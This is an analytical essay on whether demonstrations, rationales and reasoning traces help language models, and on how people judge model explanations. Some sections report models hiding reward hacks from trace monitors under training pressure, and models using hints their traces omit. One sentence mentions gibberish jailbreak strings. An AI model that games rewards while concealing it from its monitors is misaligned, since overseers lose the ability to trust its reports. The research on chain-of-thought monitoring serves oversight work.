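Another way to explain a task is to give worked examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, usually gave models 16 examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new case. They then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, scores fell by an average of only 2.6 percentage points for classification and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions.

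Min and colleagues changed other parts of the examples to find out what was helping:

- Replacing the texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly.
- Removing the pairing of texts and labels left the examples about as useful as none, or worse.

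The examples therefore helped through their format, subject matter and list of possible answers. Min and colleagues conclude that the models had probably learned to connect good reviews with the word "positive" during their original training, and that the examples only showed them which task to do. If so, examples should help much less with a task the model has not already learned.

This conclusion was too general. Even in the original study, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial texts. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reported that the effect of correct labels varied with the set-up, including model size and prompt wording.

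Random labels are also a weak test of whether a model can learn from examples. They define no alternative task, so a reader who noticed that they made no sense might reasonably ignore them, just as people ignored the remarks about grammar. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly argues that random labels test whether a model can tolerate noise, not whether it can adopt a new meaning. Consistently swapping the labels is a better test, because examples that label every good review "negative" and every bad one "positive" clearly imply a rule that conflicts with the words' usual meanings.

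*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) used this test and graded the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the swapped examples perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored them would do as well as it did without the swap. Small models lost only a little accuracy. Some larger models fell well below 50%, which means they were following the examples even though these contradicted the usual meanings of the words. GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Someone who tested only small models, or only random labels, would have wrongly concluded that language models cannot learn a new rule from examples.

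In 2022, Lampinen and colleagues added explanations to the worked examples in a prompt and compared them with matched controls, texts that superficially resemble the explanations but do not explain the examples. The real explanations helped more than the controls. If the controls had the same format and length as the explanations, neither can account for the difference, so the explanations' content probably helped the models. Yet according to Webson and Pavlick, the same study found that it made no difference whether the instructions described the task correctly. Apparently, a model can use the content of one part of a prompt without being affected by the content of another.

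If an explanation raises accuracy more than a matched control does, that is good evidence that its content matters, but it does not show that the model interprets the explanation as intended. For instance, the explanation might help by mentioning a relevant fact, even if the model misses how the author thought that fact should decide the answer.

### Replacing a rationale with blanks

The content of a rationale can also lower accuracy. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of LLaMA-2-7B, a fairly small open model, on 18 tasks. One version learned to give only the answer, and the other learned to write a rationale first. GPT-3.5 wrote the training rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. Learning to write rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on each of the four sets of maths problems,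 but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the harm came from what the rationales said or from having to write something before the answer. In three of the tasks, they replaced each rationale with a row of 32, 38 or 55 meaningless placeholders, depending on the average length of the task's rationales. The model still produced extra text and did extra processing before answering. Accuracy returned to roughly the level of the model that gave only answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the content of the rationales caused the harm, and that neither the format nor the extra computation did.

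The conclusion seems right for these three tasks. The blanks did not improve on answering directly, so extra processing alone apparently did not help. But the tasks were about word meanings, duplicate questions and what a blank in a sentence refers to. There was no blank version of the maths problems, so the experiment does not show how much of the large gain in maths came from the content of the rationales.

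"Content" here also includes the rationales that the trained model wrote, which could be much worse than the ones it had learned from. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o check 360 of the training rationales. It judged only one unhelpful, and they thought it was wrong about that one. They also looked at 100 questions that the trained model got wrong with rationales and right without them. In 57 cases, the model's reasoning was illogical. For example, one question said that Jeffrey always stays up later than Hunter because somebody wakes up late, and asked who wakes up late. The model wrote that Jeffrey stays up later because the other person wakes up late, and chose Hunter. In another 18 cases the reasoning missed the point, and in 23 it did little more than repeat the question.

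The blank-rationale experiment separates the effect of a rationale's content from the effect of extra computation. It cannot show whether the meaning or the keywords matter, because the placeholders remove both. Testing that would require rationales with the same words but a different meaning.

Instructions can make a model's written reasoning look more like what researchers want without clearly affecting whether it finds the right answer, so it is worth measuring both. *Beyond Accuracy: A Diagnostic Benchmark for Hypothesis-Driven Experiment Planning in LLM Agents* (2026) asks models to plan experiments that will reveal which of several possible mechanisms is at work in a system. When nine models were explicitly instructed to reason in four steps, all nine scored higher for how well they reasoned about what each possibility predicted. The quality of the experiments they proposed changed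 by smaller amounts and less consistently. Changes in how often they identified the right system ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and none was clearly different from zero.

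## Reasoning steps that help even when they are wrong

Zhu and colleagues' model learned from rationales that another model had written, whereas reasoning models learn from traces they write themselves. Their training usually rewards only the answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) explains that when DeepSeek-R1, an open model, reached the right answer in training, a trace with a mistake received the same reward as one without.

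R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek's R1, mixed English and Chinese in its traces. DeepSeek then trained the model on carefully chosen English traces to make its own traces readable, but according to Kambhampati and colleagues, this made its answers less accurate.

The steps in such traces are hard to check because a trace can run to dozens of pages of loosely worded text. For *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models on a task where a program can check every step.

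### Mazes with checkable steps

The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard algorithm, A*, solves it by keeping a list of cells to explore. For each cell it adds g, the number of steps from the start, to h, the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell five steps from the start, three columns and four rows from the goal, has g = 5, h = 7 and a total of 12. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total off the list ("closes" it) and adds that cell's open neighbours ("creates" them). When it closes the goal, it traces the path back to the start.

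The trace is a log of these operations. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) had already found that models trained on such logs usually beat models trained only on the final paths. Valmeekam and colleagues added a checker that replays a model's trace and rejects it if, for example, the model closes a cell that was never on the list, enters a wall, or gives a path that differs from the one its search found.

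They trained a model from scratch on 500,000 mazes with correct traces. It found a correct path in 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7% of those paths came after a valid trace. The link between correct paths and valid traces was weaker in other set-ups. A model trained on mazes with loops solved 56.2% of new ones, and 81.1% of its correct paths came after a valid trace. They tested another model on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training data. On the hardest of these, it found a correct path 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those paths came after a valid trace.

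Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if valid traces reliably predicted correct paths, these figures would always be 100%. That is a strict standard, because a trace can be thousands of words and numbers long, and a single slip makes it invalid even if the rest of the search was sound and useful.

In their breakdown of errors across five types of maze, 42.6% of the first model's responses contained no error. In another 8.2%, the trace followed the rules of A* but the model gave a different path from the one in the trace. So for about one in six of the traces that followed the rules, the model's answer did not come from its written steps.

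### Training on another maze's steps

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces. Each maze kept its correct path but got the trace of a different maze, with different walls and a different start and goal. A model trained on these swapped traces learned to write a search of some other maze and then solve the one it was given. None of its traces were valid, but it solved 83.3% of new mazes, slightly more than the model trained on correct traces. A model trained on paths without traces solved 10.0%.

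On mazes with loops, swapping the traces raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%. The advantage remained when the researchers repeated the training from a different random starting point.

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy dipped when some traces were swapped and recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. A plausible reason is that a model can learn to read the path off the trace if the traces are always correct, or to ignore the trace if they are always irrelevant. In a mixture, it would have to work out each time whether to rely on the trace.

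If this is the reason, the model trained on correct traces may well have been using them. The model trained on swapped traces reached a similar accuracy though its traces contained no information about the maze, but two models with similar scores need not work in the same way. The experiment shows that meaningful steps are unnecessary for high accuracy in this task. To find out whether the first model relied on its steps, researchers would have to change a step and see whether the path changed.

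It is also unclear why irrelevant traces help so much. They might give the model more computation before it answers, or teach it something general about moving through grids. Training a model on blank filler of the same length would help distinguish between these explanations.

Results from a larger model are less favourable to swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on 50,000 mazes with traces written in English sentences. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

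| Model and test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, same type as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small model, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Small model, caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, same type as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

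The larger model also did far better with swapped traces than it had before any maze training, so Valmeekam and colleagues describe the two sets of results as largely consistent. But it did about as well or better with no traces, so the swapped ones probably didn't help. On mazes with long corridors, correct traces added 21 points and swapped ones added nothing, so the content of the steps seems to have mattered for a model that can already read English.

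### Long traces for easy problems

A long trace may not mean that a model is thinking hard, although people often take it that way. In the maze experiments, trace length closely tracked the length of the A* search on familiar types of maze (a rank correlation of 0.98), but the correlation fell to 0.02 on unfamiliar mazes with loops.

The researchers also gave the model 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, where a person would see the answer at once. It solved five, and on many of the others it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). A person who wrote that much about an empty grid would be badly confused, but this model had not been trained on anything like one.

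The maze results bear on a dispute in the journal *PNAS*. De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that the amount of thinking a problem requires is similar for people and reasoning models, using trace length as the measure for the models. Vankov and colleagues replied that such correlations do not establish that the two reason alike. In the maze experiments, a near-perfect correlation disappeared when the problems changed, though the model was much simpler than the ones in the dispute.

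### Wrong steps in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar experiment on questions about text. One question was who else employed a man while he worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. A correct trace gives the type of question ("during") and the fact that answers it, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gives the wrong type and an irrelevant fact. In the training data, both kinds of trace ended with the right answer.

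This study is sometimes summarised as showing that incorrect traces work better. They did on the time questions (CoTemp) with two small models, but the full results are mixed:

| Questions and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
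| MARCO (web searches), Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (simple stories), Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on correct traces worked better than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons. Training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five, so written steps were of little use for most of these tasks.

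The two small models in the "incorrect" condition were trained on wrong facts, but they still cited the right fact in 57% and 74% of their traces on the time questions. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the structure of the traces but not their meaning. This would explain why wrong traces often did little harm, but not why correct traces did better on the web searches.

They also compared the short correct traces with long ones from DeepSeek-R1. Training on R1's traces gave the most accurate answers for all but one of the models they tried. Yet people rated R1's traces about 3.4 out of 5 for clarity, and the short ones about 4.8. The text that best helps a model learn a task may not be the best explanation of that task for a person.

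### The case against "thinking"

Kambhampati and colleagues draw on both studies, which come from their own group, to argue that researchers should stop calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking". They consider the words harmful because they lead people to assume that a trace shows what the model is doing, to read its length as effort, and to trust answers they cannot check. The first assumption is common. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, which is another name for a trace. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers rest a central claim on the trace accurately describing what the model does.

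Kambhampati and colleagues criticize DeepSeek's report of an "aha moment", in which R1 wrote "aha" partway through a problem, as if it had suddenly seen the solution. They argue that a person's "aha" marks a change of internal state, while the model has no such state and has merely added a word to its text. They are right that the word itself is poor evidence of such a change, but they go too far in denying that the model has any such state. A model's internal activity changes as it processes text, and something relevant could have changed just before the word appeared. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

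They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A such that

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

Training teaches the model to produce a useful A, which need not make sense to people. Strings of gibberish can get models to ignore their safety training, so text can affect a model strongly without being readable. But the inequality also holds when A is a clear and correct derivation that the model follows step by step. It therefore allows for meaningless traces but gives no reason to think that a particular trace is meaningless.

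Their conclusion is more moderate than their title. They claim only that traces need not have an interpretable meaning, and that any resemblance to human reasoning may come from imitating human text. They exclude requests that a model sends to other software, because that software has to be able to process them. They recommend deciding whether to trust an answer by checking the answer itself. This is good advice where a checker exists, as it does for mazes, but it helps less with a medical recommendation or a legal judgement, where people turn to the reasons partly because they can't check the answer.

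It is unclear whether these findings apply to the largest models. The small maze model was not trained on any English, so "close" and "create" meant only what its training data made them mean. A frontier model has learned from a great deal of text in which the steps of an argument bear on its conclusion. That training gives it a way to use steps that was not available to the small model, and the results for Qwen3-8B suggest that this difference can matter.

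However, frontier models are also trained with rewards for correct answers. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models this way too. The accuracy of the model that had learned from mazes with loops rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the other model trained on correct traces, that share stayed at about 97% to 98%. Rewarding answers can therefore weaken the link between steps and answers, but it doesn't always.

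### When a model needs its written steps

There is good reason to expect that models sometimes depend on their traces. A language model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculation steps that build on one another it can do before producing the next word. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start from that result on the next pass. It could not do a long enough calculation without writing something down.

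The experiments fit this argument only in part. The small maze model went from 10.0% to 79.9% when it learned to write traces, and Zhu and colleagues' model gained more than 40 points on maths problems. But swapped traces helped the maze model just as much, so it needed to write text, though not necessarily about the maze. Qwen3-8B solved 99.7% of mazes of the same type without writing any steps. Lehnert and colleagues likewise found that, with enough training data, a model that gave only paths could match the weakest model that wrote traces. How much a model needs written steps therefore depends on the model, its training and the task.

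Korbak and colleagues (2025) base an AI safety proposal on this kind of dependence. They argue that a model has to use its trace as working memory on hard enough tasks, so people or programs that read the trace have a chance of noticing a plan to misbehave. They call this opportunity "fragile" because changes in training could make traces less informative. Kambhampati and colleagues treat this caveat as a concession, and think it unwise to rely on traces for monitoring in safety-critical uses until there is better evidence that traces correspond to internal computation. Barez and colleagues also want separate tests of faithfulness, but would continue to use traces for monitoring.

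Reasoning traces are useful for monitoring if they mention misbehaviour often enough to be worth reading, even when they don't fully explain the model's behaviour. Researchers can measure how often they mention it.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues added a hint such as "the answer is C" to questions. Models usually chose the hinted answer, often when they would have answered differently without it. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Most reasoning traces justified the answer as though the model had worked it out from the question.

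Barez and colleagues describe an example of this from Anthropic's study of Claude's internal features. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its trace showed a calculation that gave a cosine of 0.8 and a final result of 4. The researchers found that, internally, the model had worked backward from the hint to get 0.8, a value that would lead to 4. A reader checking the trace for consistency would therefore have found that the steps fit the answer.

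Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A trace that omits the hint may still describe other steps that affected the answer. But the omission can be what matters for monitoring. If the hint had been a leaked answer key, someone relying on the traces would have missed most of the cheating.

Training can make such omissions more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalized "reward hacks", which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, and the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its trace. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by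 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the traces, the traces mentioned hacks about as often as before. So the penalty is probably why the mentions stopped in the other run.

The traces included mentions of almost 89% of the hacks before the penalty had taken effect, and nearly 64% at the end. These figures are evidence against the idea that traces give a reader no information about what a model is doing. The drop also supports the worry that traces are fragile, since someone who saw only those from the end of the run would have underestimated how much the model was hacking.

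### Human and model traces side by side

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models with 1,346 records of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. The comparison covers 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a step, going back after a mistake and judging whether one knows enough to continue.

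Nearly all of these elements appeared in the models' traces, so a list of human-like behaviours would hardly distinguish people from models. The two groups differed in when the elements appeared and how they related to success. When people got a problem wrong, their accounts tended to become incoherent and to include more remarks about their own knowledge and limits, whereas the models' wrong traces remained highly coherent. Muddled working, which can show a teacher that a student is lost, would therefore be a much less useful sign with a model.

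Models also tended to start building a solution before setting out what the problem involved, whereas successful traces from both people and models usually began with the problem's main features and constraints. Li and colleagues used this finding to write instructions telling models which steps to take and in what order. The instructions for a dilemma were to identify the conflicting values, list possible ways to resolve the conflict and then follow the consequences of each. The strongest models improved by 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas and 9.7 points on loosely defined problems in general, but weaker models got worse.

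The comparison is between two kinds of text, and neither directly records what produced the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson on how little people's explanations may reveal about their own mental processes. The instructions provide better evidence that the order of steps matters to the strongest models, because accuracy changed when the researchers changed them. But naming the conflicting values in a dilemma may help by bringing in relevant considerations, whatever order the model takes them in. Giving models the same instructions in a scrambled order would test that.

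## Why explanations that sound right are scored as right

People tend to compare an explanation of a model's answer with the reasons they would have given. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) turned this idea into a formula in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* and tested it on saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced an image classifier. According to their theory, people who see no map expect the classifier to label the picture as they would. When they see one, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and their expectation shifts towards the label whose map it most resembles.

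For a picture x, a label c and a map e, Bayes' rule gives

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here P(c | x) is how likely people think label c is before they see the map, and p(e | c, x) is how likely they would be to offer this map as their own explanation for c. The sum runs over all the available labels. Suppose people think there is an 80% chance that the classifier chose "toaster" and a 20% chance that it chose "quill". If they would be twelve times as likely to give this map to explain "quill" as to explain "toaster", the probability they assign to "quill" rises to (0.2 × 12) / (0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.75.

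In the experiment, participants looked at 89 pictures and guessed which of two labels the classifier ResNet-50 had chosen for each. One of the two labels was always correct. Participants who saw no maps guessed that ResNet-50 had chosen the correct label 73% of the time, but it had done so for only 30 of the pictures (34%). Maps made participants about 14 percentage points better at predicting its mistakes, but slightly worse at predicting its correct answers. On 33 of the 89 pictures, the map made their guesses less accurate.

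The formula's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's accuracy when they saw the maps. This figure slightly overstates the support for the theory, because the formula starts from the guesses of participants who saw no maps, and those guesses alone would probably have predicted accuracy fairly well. The full formula predicted accuracy better than a version that used only those guesses, which is stronger evidence. The 73% is harder to interpret. Participants may have assumed that the classifier saw what they saw, or that image classifiers are usually right, and both beliefs lead to the same guess on pictures that people find easy.

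### Projecting oneself and projecting people in general

Decisions that depend on taste avoid this problem, because there is no correct answer to expect. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) report a laboratory experiment from January 2025 in which 300 people in the United States made nine choices about money. Most were matters of taste, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction close to its average choice.

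People gave away 27 tokens on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine tasks, the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what the model chose. In one gamble, people wagered 32 tokens on average and predicted that GPT-4o would wager more (36), but it wagered only 12. This is what He and colleagues call anthropomorphic projection, the expectation that the model will choose as people in general do.

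Self-projection is the expectation that the model will choose as you do. It doesn't show up in averages, because generous and selfish people err in opposite directions. He and colleagues therefore compared individuals, and found that someone who gave 10 tokens more than another person predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. The relationship was positive in all nine tasks. It also held for dividing 200 tokens, a task participants had not done themselves, so they had no earlier answer to repeat. Their generosity in the other giving tasks predicted their guesses for this task much better than their appetite for risk did.

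A model that chose more like the average person would reduce the first error but would not remove the second, because a single answer can't match 300 people who want different things. Experience with AI tools made little difference to self-projection. In a follow-up, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead of the model's and projected their own choices onto them about as strongly, so people seem to be applying an ordinary social habit to the model.

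These results do not show that participants believed GPT-4o reasons as they do. Some probably had no idea what it would choose and started from their own choice, a possibility that He and colleagues also raise. The effect on readers could be similar either way, because a reader who starts from their own reasons has little cause to question an explanation that repeats them.

### The reason a reader adds to a highlight

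Explanations always leave something out, and readers fill the gaps. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, give the example of a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made it mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign, so it was going too fast when it hit a bump and left the road. An explanation stating only that the sign had influenced the car's speed would be true, but a reader could easily conclude that the car had read the sign correctly and ignored it. Training doesn't prevent such mistakes. Computer-science students specialising in AI also read human-like thinking into explanations in a study by Ehsan and colleagues, which Jacovi and colleagues cite.

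Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, distinguish two things a reader takes from an explanation: causal attribution, the account of what led to the answer, and social attribution, the human-like purpose or reasoning the reader sees behind it. An explanation can describe the causes accurately and still lead readers to infer a purpose that isn't there.

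Their example is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model that classifies it has two parts. A selector highlights some words, and a predictor sees only those words and decides whether the review is positive or negative. The model highlights "disappointed" and answers "negative", as follows:

1. In the training data, "Iran" went with negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed".
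2. Developers trained the selector to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It has learned to respond to "Iran" by highlighting "disappointed".
3. The predictor receives "disappointed" and answers "negative".

This highlight is faithful by the usual standard, because the predictor received only the highlighted words. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the answer to "positive", even though the mild complaint would still be there. A reader would naturally infer instead that the model had taken the complaint too seriously.

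A highlight can also convey the answer in a way unrelated to what the words mean. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that highlights the first word of a positive review and the first two words of a negative one, so the predictor only has to count the highlighted words. To find out whether real highlights contain such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate model to guess a system's answers from only the positions of its highlights. On film reviews, it was right 54% of the time for one system and 69% for another, where chance was 50%. The positions therefore contained some information about the answer, although, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictors used it.

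Readers may not be able to learn how a selector works from examples of the words it highlights. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". When the model's answer stayed the same, the highlighted words still changed in about 34% of cases for one model and 23% for another. Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten examples of a model's highlights and tried to match further highlights to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, close to chance.

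Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model first answers from the full text and a selector then looks for words that would produce the same answer by themselves. Such a highlight supports only the claim that these words are enough for this answer. It might still miss "Iran", since "disappointed" alone could also produce "negative". Zheng and colleagues would rather keep the selection first and make the selector itself understandable. They object that models may respond arbitrarily to text with words missing. Jacovi and Goldberg partly meet this objection by also training their model on such text.

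People can even misjudge how strongly an explanation marks a word. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), 50 people looked at 150 sentences from reviews. The shading behind each word supposedly showed its importance to a model, but it was random. When people rated one word's importance from 1 to 7, they responded to the shading, but they also rated short words lower and strongly positive or negative words higher.

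The effect of length may be visual, since a longer word has a larger coloured area. It disappeared when Schuff and colleagues used bar charts instead. The effect of emotional words looks more like projection, because participants thought the model was judging whether reviews were positive, and a person would use emotional words to judge that.

### Comparison with human rationales

Researchers often score a highlight by its overlap with the words people marked, and a written explanation by the phrases it shares with one a person wrote. In the film example, people would mark "disappointed", so the misleading highlight would get a perfect score. A highlight of "Iran" would get zero, even though replacing that word was what changed the answer.

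The score can even favour an explanation of an answer the model did not give. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the case where the correct answer is A and the model answers B. The human explanation supports A, so the model scores higher if its explanation also supports A than if it explains B. These comparisons measure plausibility, so a developer who trains a model to raise such a score is training it to produce convincing explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this an ethical problem because readers want to understand a decision rather than be persuaded of it.

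### Deleting the words in a rationale

Two other common scores depend on how the model behaves when researchers delete words. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose from the full text. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define the scores as follows:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p with the full text − p with only the rationale)

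comprehensiveness = max(0, p with the full text − p without the rationale)

If the model's probability p for its answer is 0.95 with the full text, 0.90 with only the highlighted words and 0.30 without them, sufficiency is 0.95 and comprehensiveness is 0.65. The answer is then almost as probable with the highlighted words alone as with the full text, and much less probable without them.

These scores measure the model's behavior, which overlap with human rationales does not, but a model's default answer can distort them. In one of Carton and colleagues' examples, a classifier correctly found no personal attack in a friendly Wikipedia comment, and the human rationale was empty because there was no attack to mark. The classifier also answered "no attack" when it received no text, so the empty rationale got a sufficiency of 0.97. Carton and colleagues recommend rescaling the score so that an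 empty rationale always gets 0.

Carton and colleagues also found that human rationales often scored poorly. One item says that a man "sits" on a couch and then that he is "laying" down. People marked those two words as the contradiction. The words scored only 0.002 for sufficiency but 0.999 for comprehensiveness, so the model needed them but could not reach its answer from them alone. Carton and colleagues count the low sufficiency score as a failure of the score, because the two words ought to be enough. But the low score is useful if we want to know what this model relies on.

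Neither score shows how a model processes the words it relies on. In the refund example, reader A works out what the sentence means, while reader B looks for the word "damaged". Both refuse the refund when "damaged" is deleted from "The lamp arrived damaged", so the word gets the same comprehensiveness score for both.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers. Researchers can measure it by how much more accurate the observer is when given the explanation along with the question. One problem is label leakage, where the explanation gives away the model's answer. Hase and colleagues give the example of a question about what marathon runners are prone to if they push themselves too hard, with "exhaustion" among the options. The model's explanation was that if you are running too hard, "you are likely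 to be exhausted". An observer could pick the model's answer from that sentence without reading the question.

Hase and colleagues therefore divide the items into two groups. An item is leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Within each group, the gain is the observer's accuracy with the question and explanation minus its accuracy with the question alone. Leakage-adjusted simulatability is the plain average of the two gains:

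adjusted gain = (gain on leaking items + gain on other items) / 2

Suppose 80 of 100 items leak. The explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 0.30 on these items and lower it by 0.05 on the other 20. The raw gain is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.23. The adjusted gain is (0.30 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.125, because it weights the two groups equally.

The adjustment does not remove all leakage. In this example the score is still positive, although the explanations did harm wherever they did not give the answer away. Reporting the two gains separately, along with the size of each group, is safer because a few odd items in a small group can change the average a lot.

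Hase and colleagues used the language model T5 as the observer. It could predict the answer from a human explanation alone for about 85% of the items in one dataset (CoS-E, common-sense questions) and 97% in another (e-SNLI, on whether one sentence follows from another). The table shows T5's accuracy when given the explanations next to the adjusted gain in percentage points.

| Who wrote the explanations | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI adjusted gain | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E adjusted gain |
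|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A model that explained every possible answer before choosing | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| A model that explained the answer it had chosen | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| A model that explained without reference to its answer | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |

On the common-sense questions, the explanations that gave the observer its highest accuracy had a slightly negative adjusted gain. On e-SNLI, the observer reached 93.7% accuracy with the last model's explanations, but their adjusted gain was strongly negative.

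Hase and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. Ratings were about a quarter of a point higher when T5 could get the answer from the explanation alone, and this was the best predictor of a high rating. The adjusted gain on an item had little relation to its rating. People may therefore reward an explanation partly for restating the answer, which would be understandable, since a good explanation usually makes the answer clear.

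T5 is an imperfect substitute for a human reader. When three of the researchers acted as the observer on 600 items, their judgements of leakage correlated with T5's at 0.53, but the gains on individual items correlated at only 0.29. Even with a perfect observer, simulatability would not test faithfulness, because an explanation written after the answer can help someone predict that answer even if the explanation played no part in producing it.

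### Trust in answers that people cannot check

Explanations matter most when readers cannot check the answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They belong to the group that ran the maze experiments and argued against calling traces "thinking".

In one study, 125 people who had finished high school each saw eight answers by DeepSeek-R1 to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Each of five groups of 25 saw something different alongside the answers.

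| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw traces accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong about as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right from wrong.

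People accepted more wrong answers only when the explanation argued for the answer, and the rise was 3.8 points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so its margin of error is about ten points either way. The rise could easily be due to chance, and so could the 7.3-point fall when the explanation gave arguments on both sides.

The result was clearer when participants were asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They agreed in 83.0% of cases after seeing an argument for the answer, but in only 56.5% after seeing the trace. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the arguments afterwards, given only the problem, R1's answer and an instruction to explain why the answer was correct. So participants gave the highest ratings for explaining R1's reasoning to texts that contained no information about it. The trace may not describe R1's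 computation faithfully, but R1 produced it while working towards the answer.

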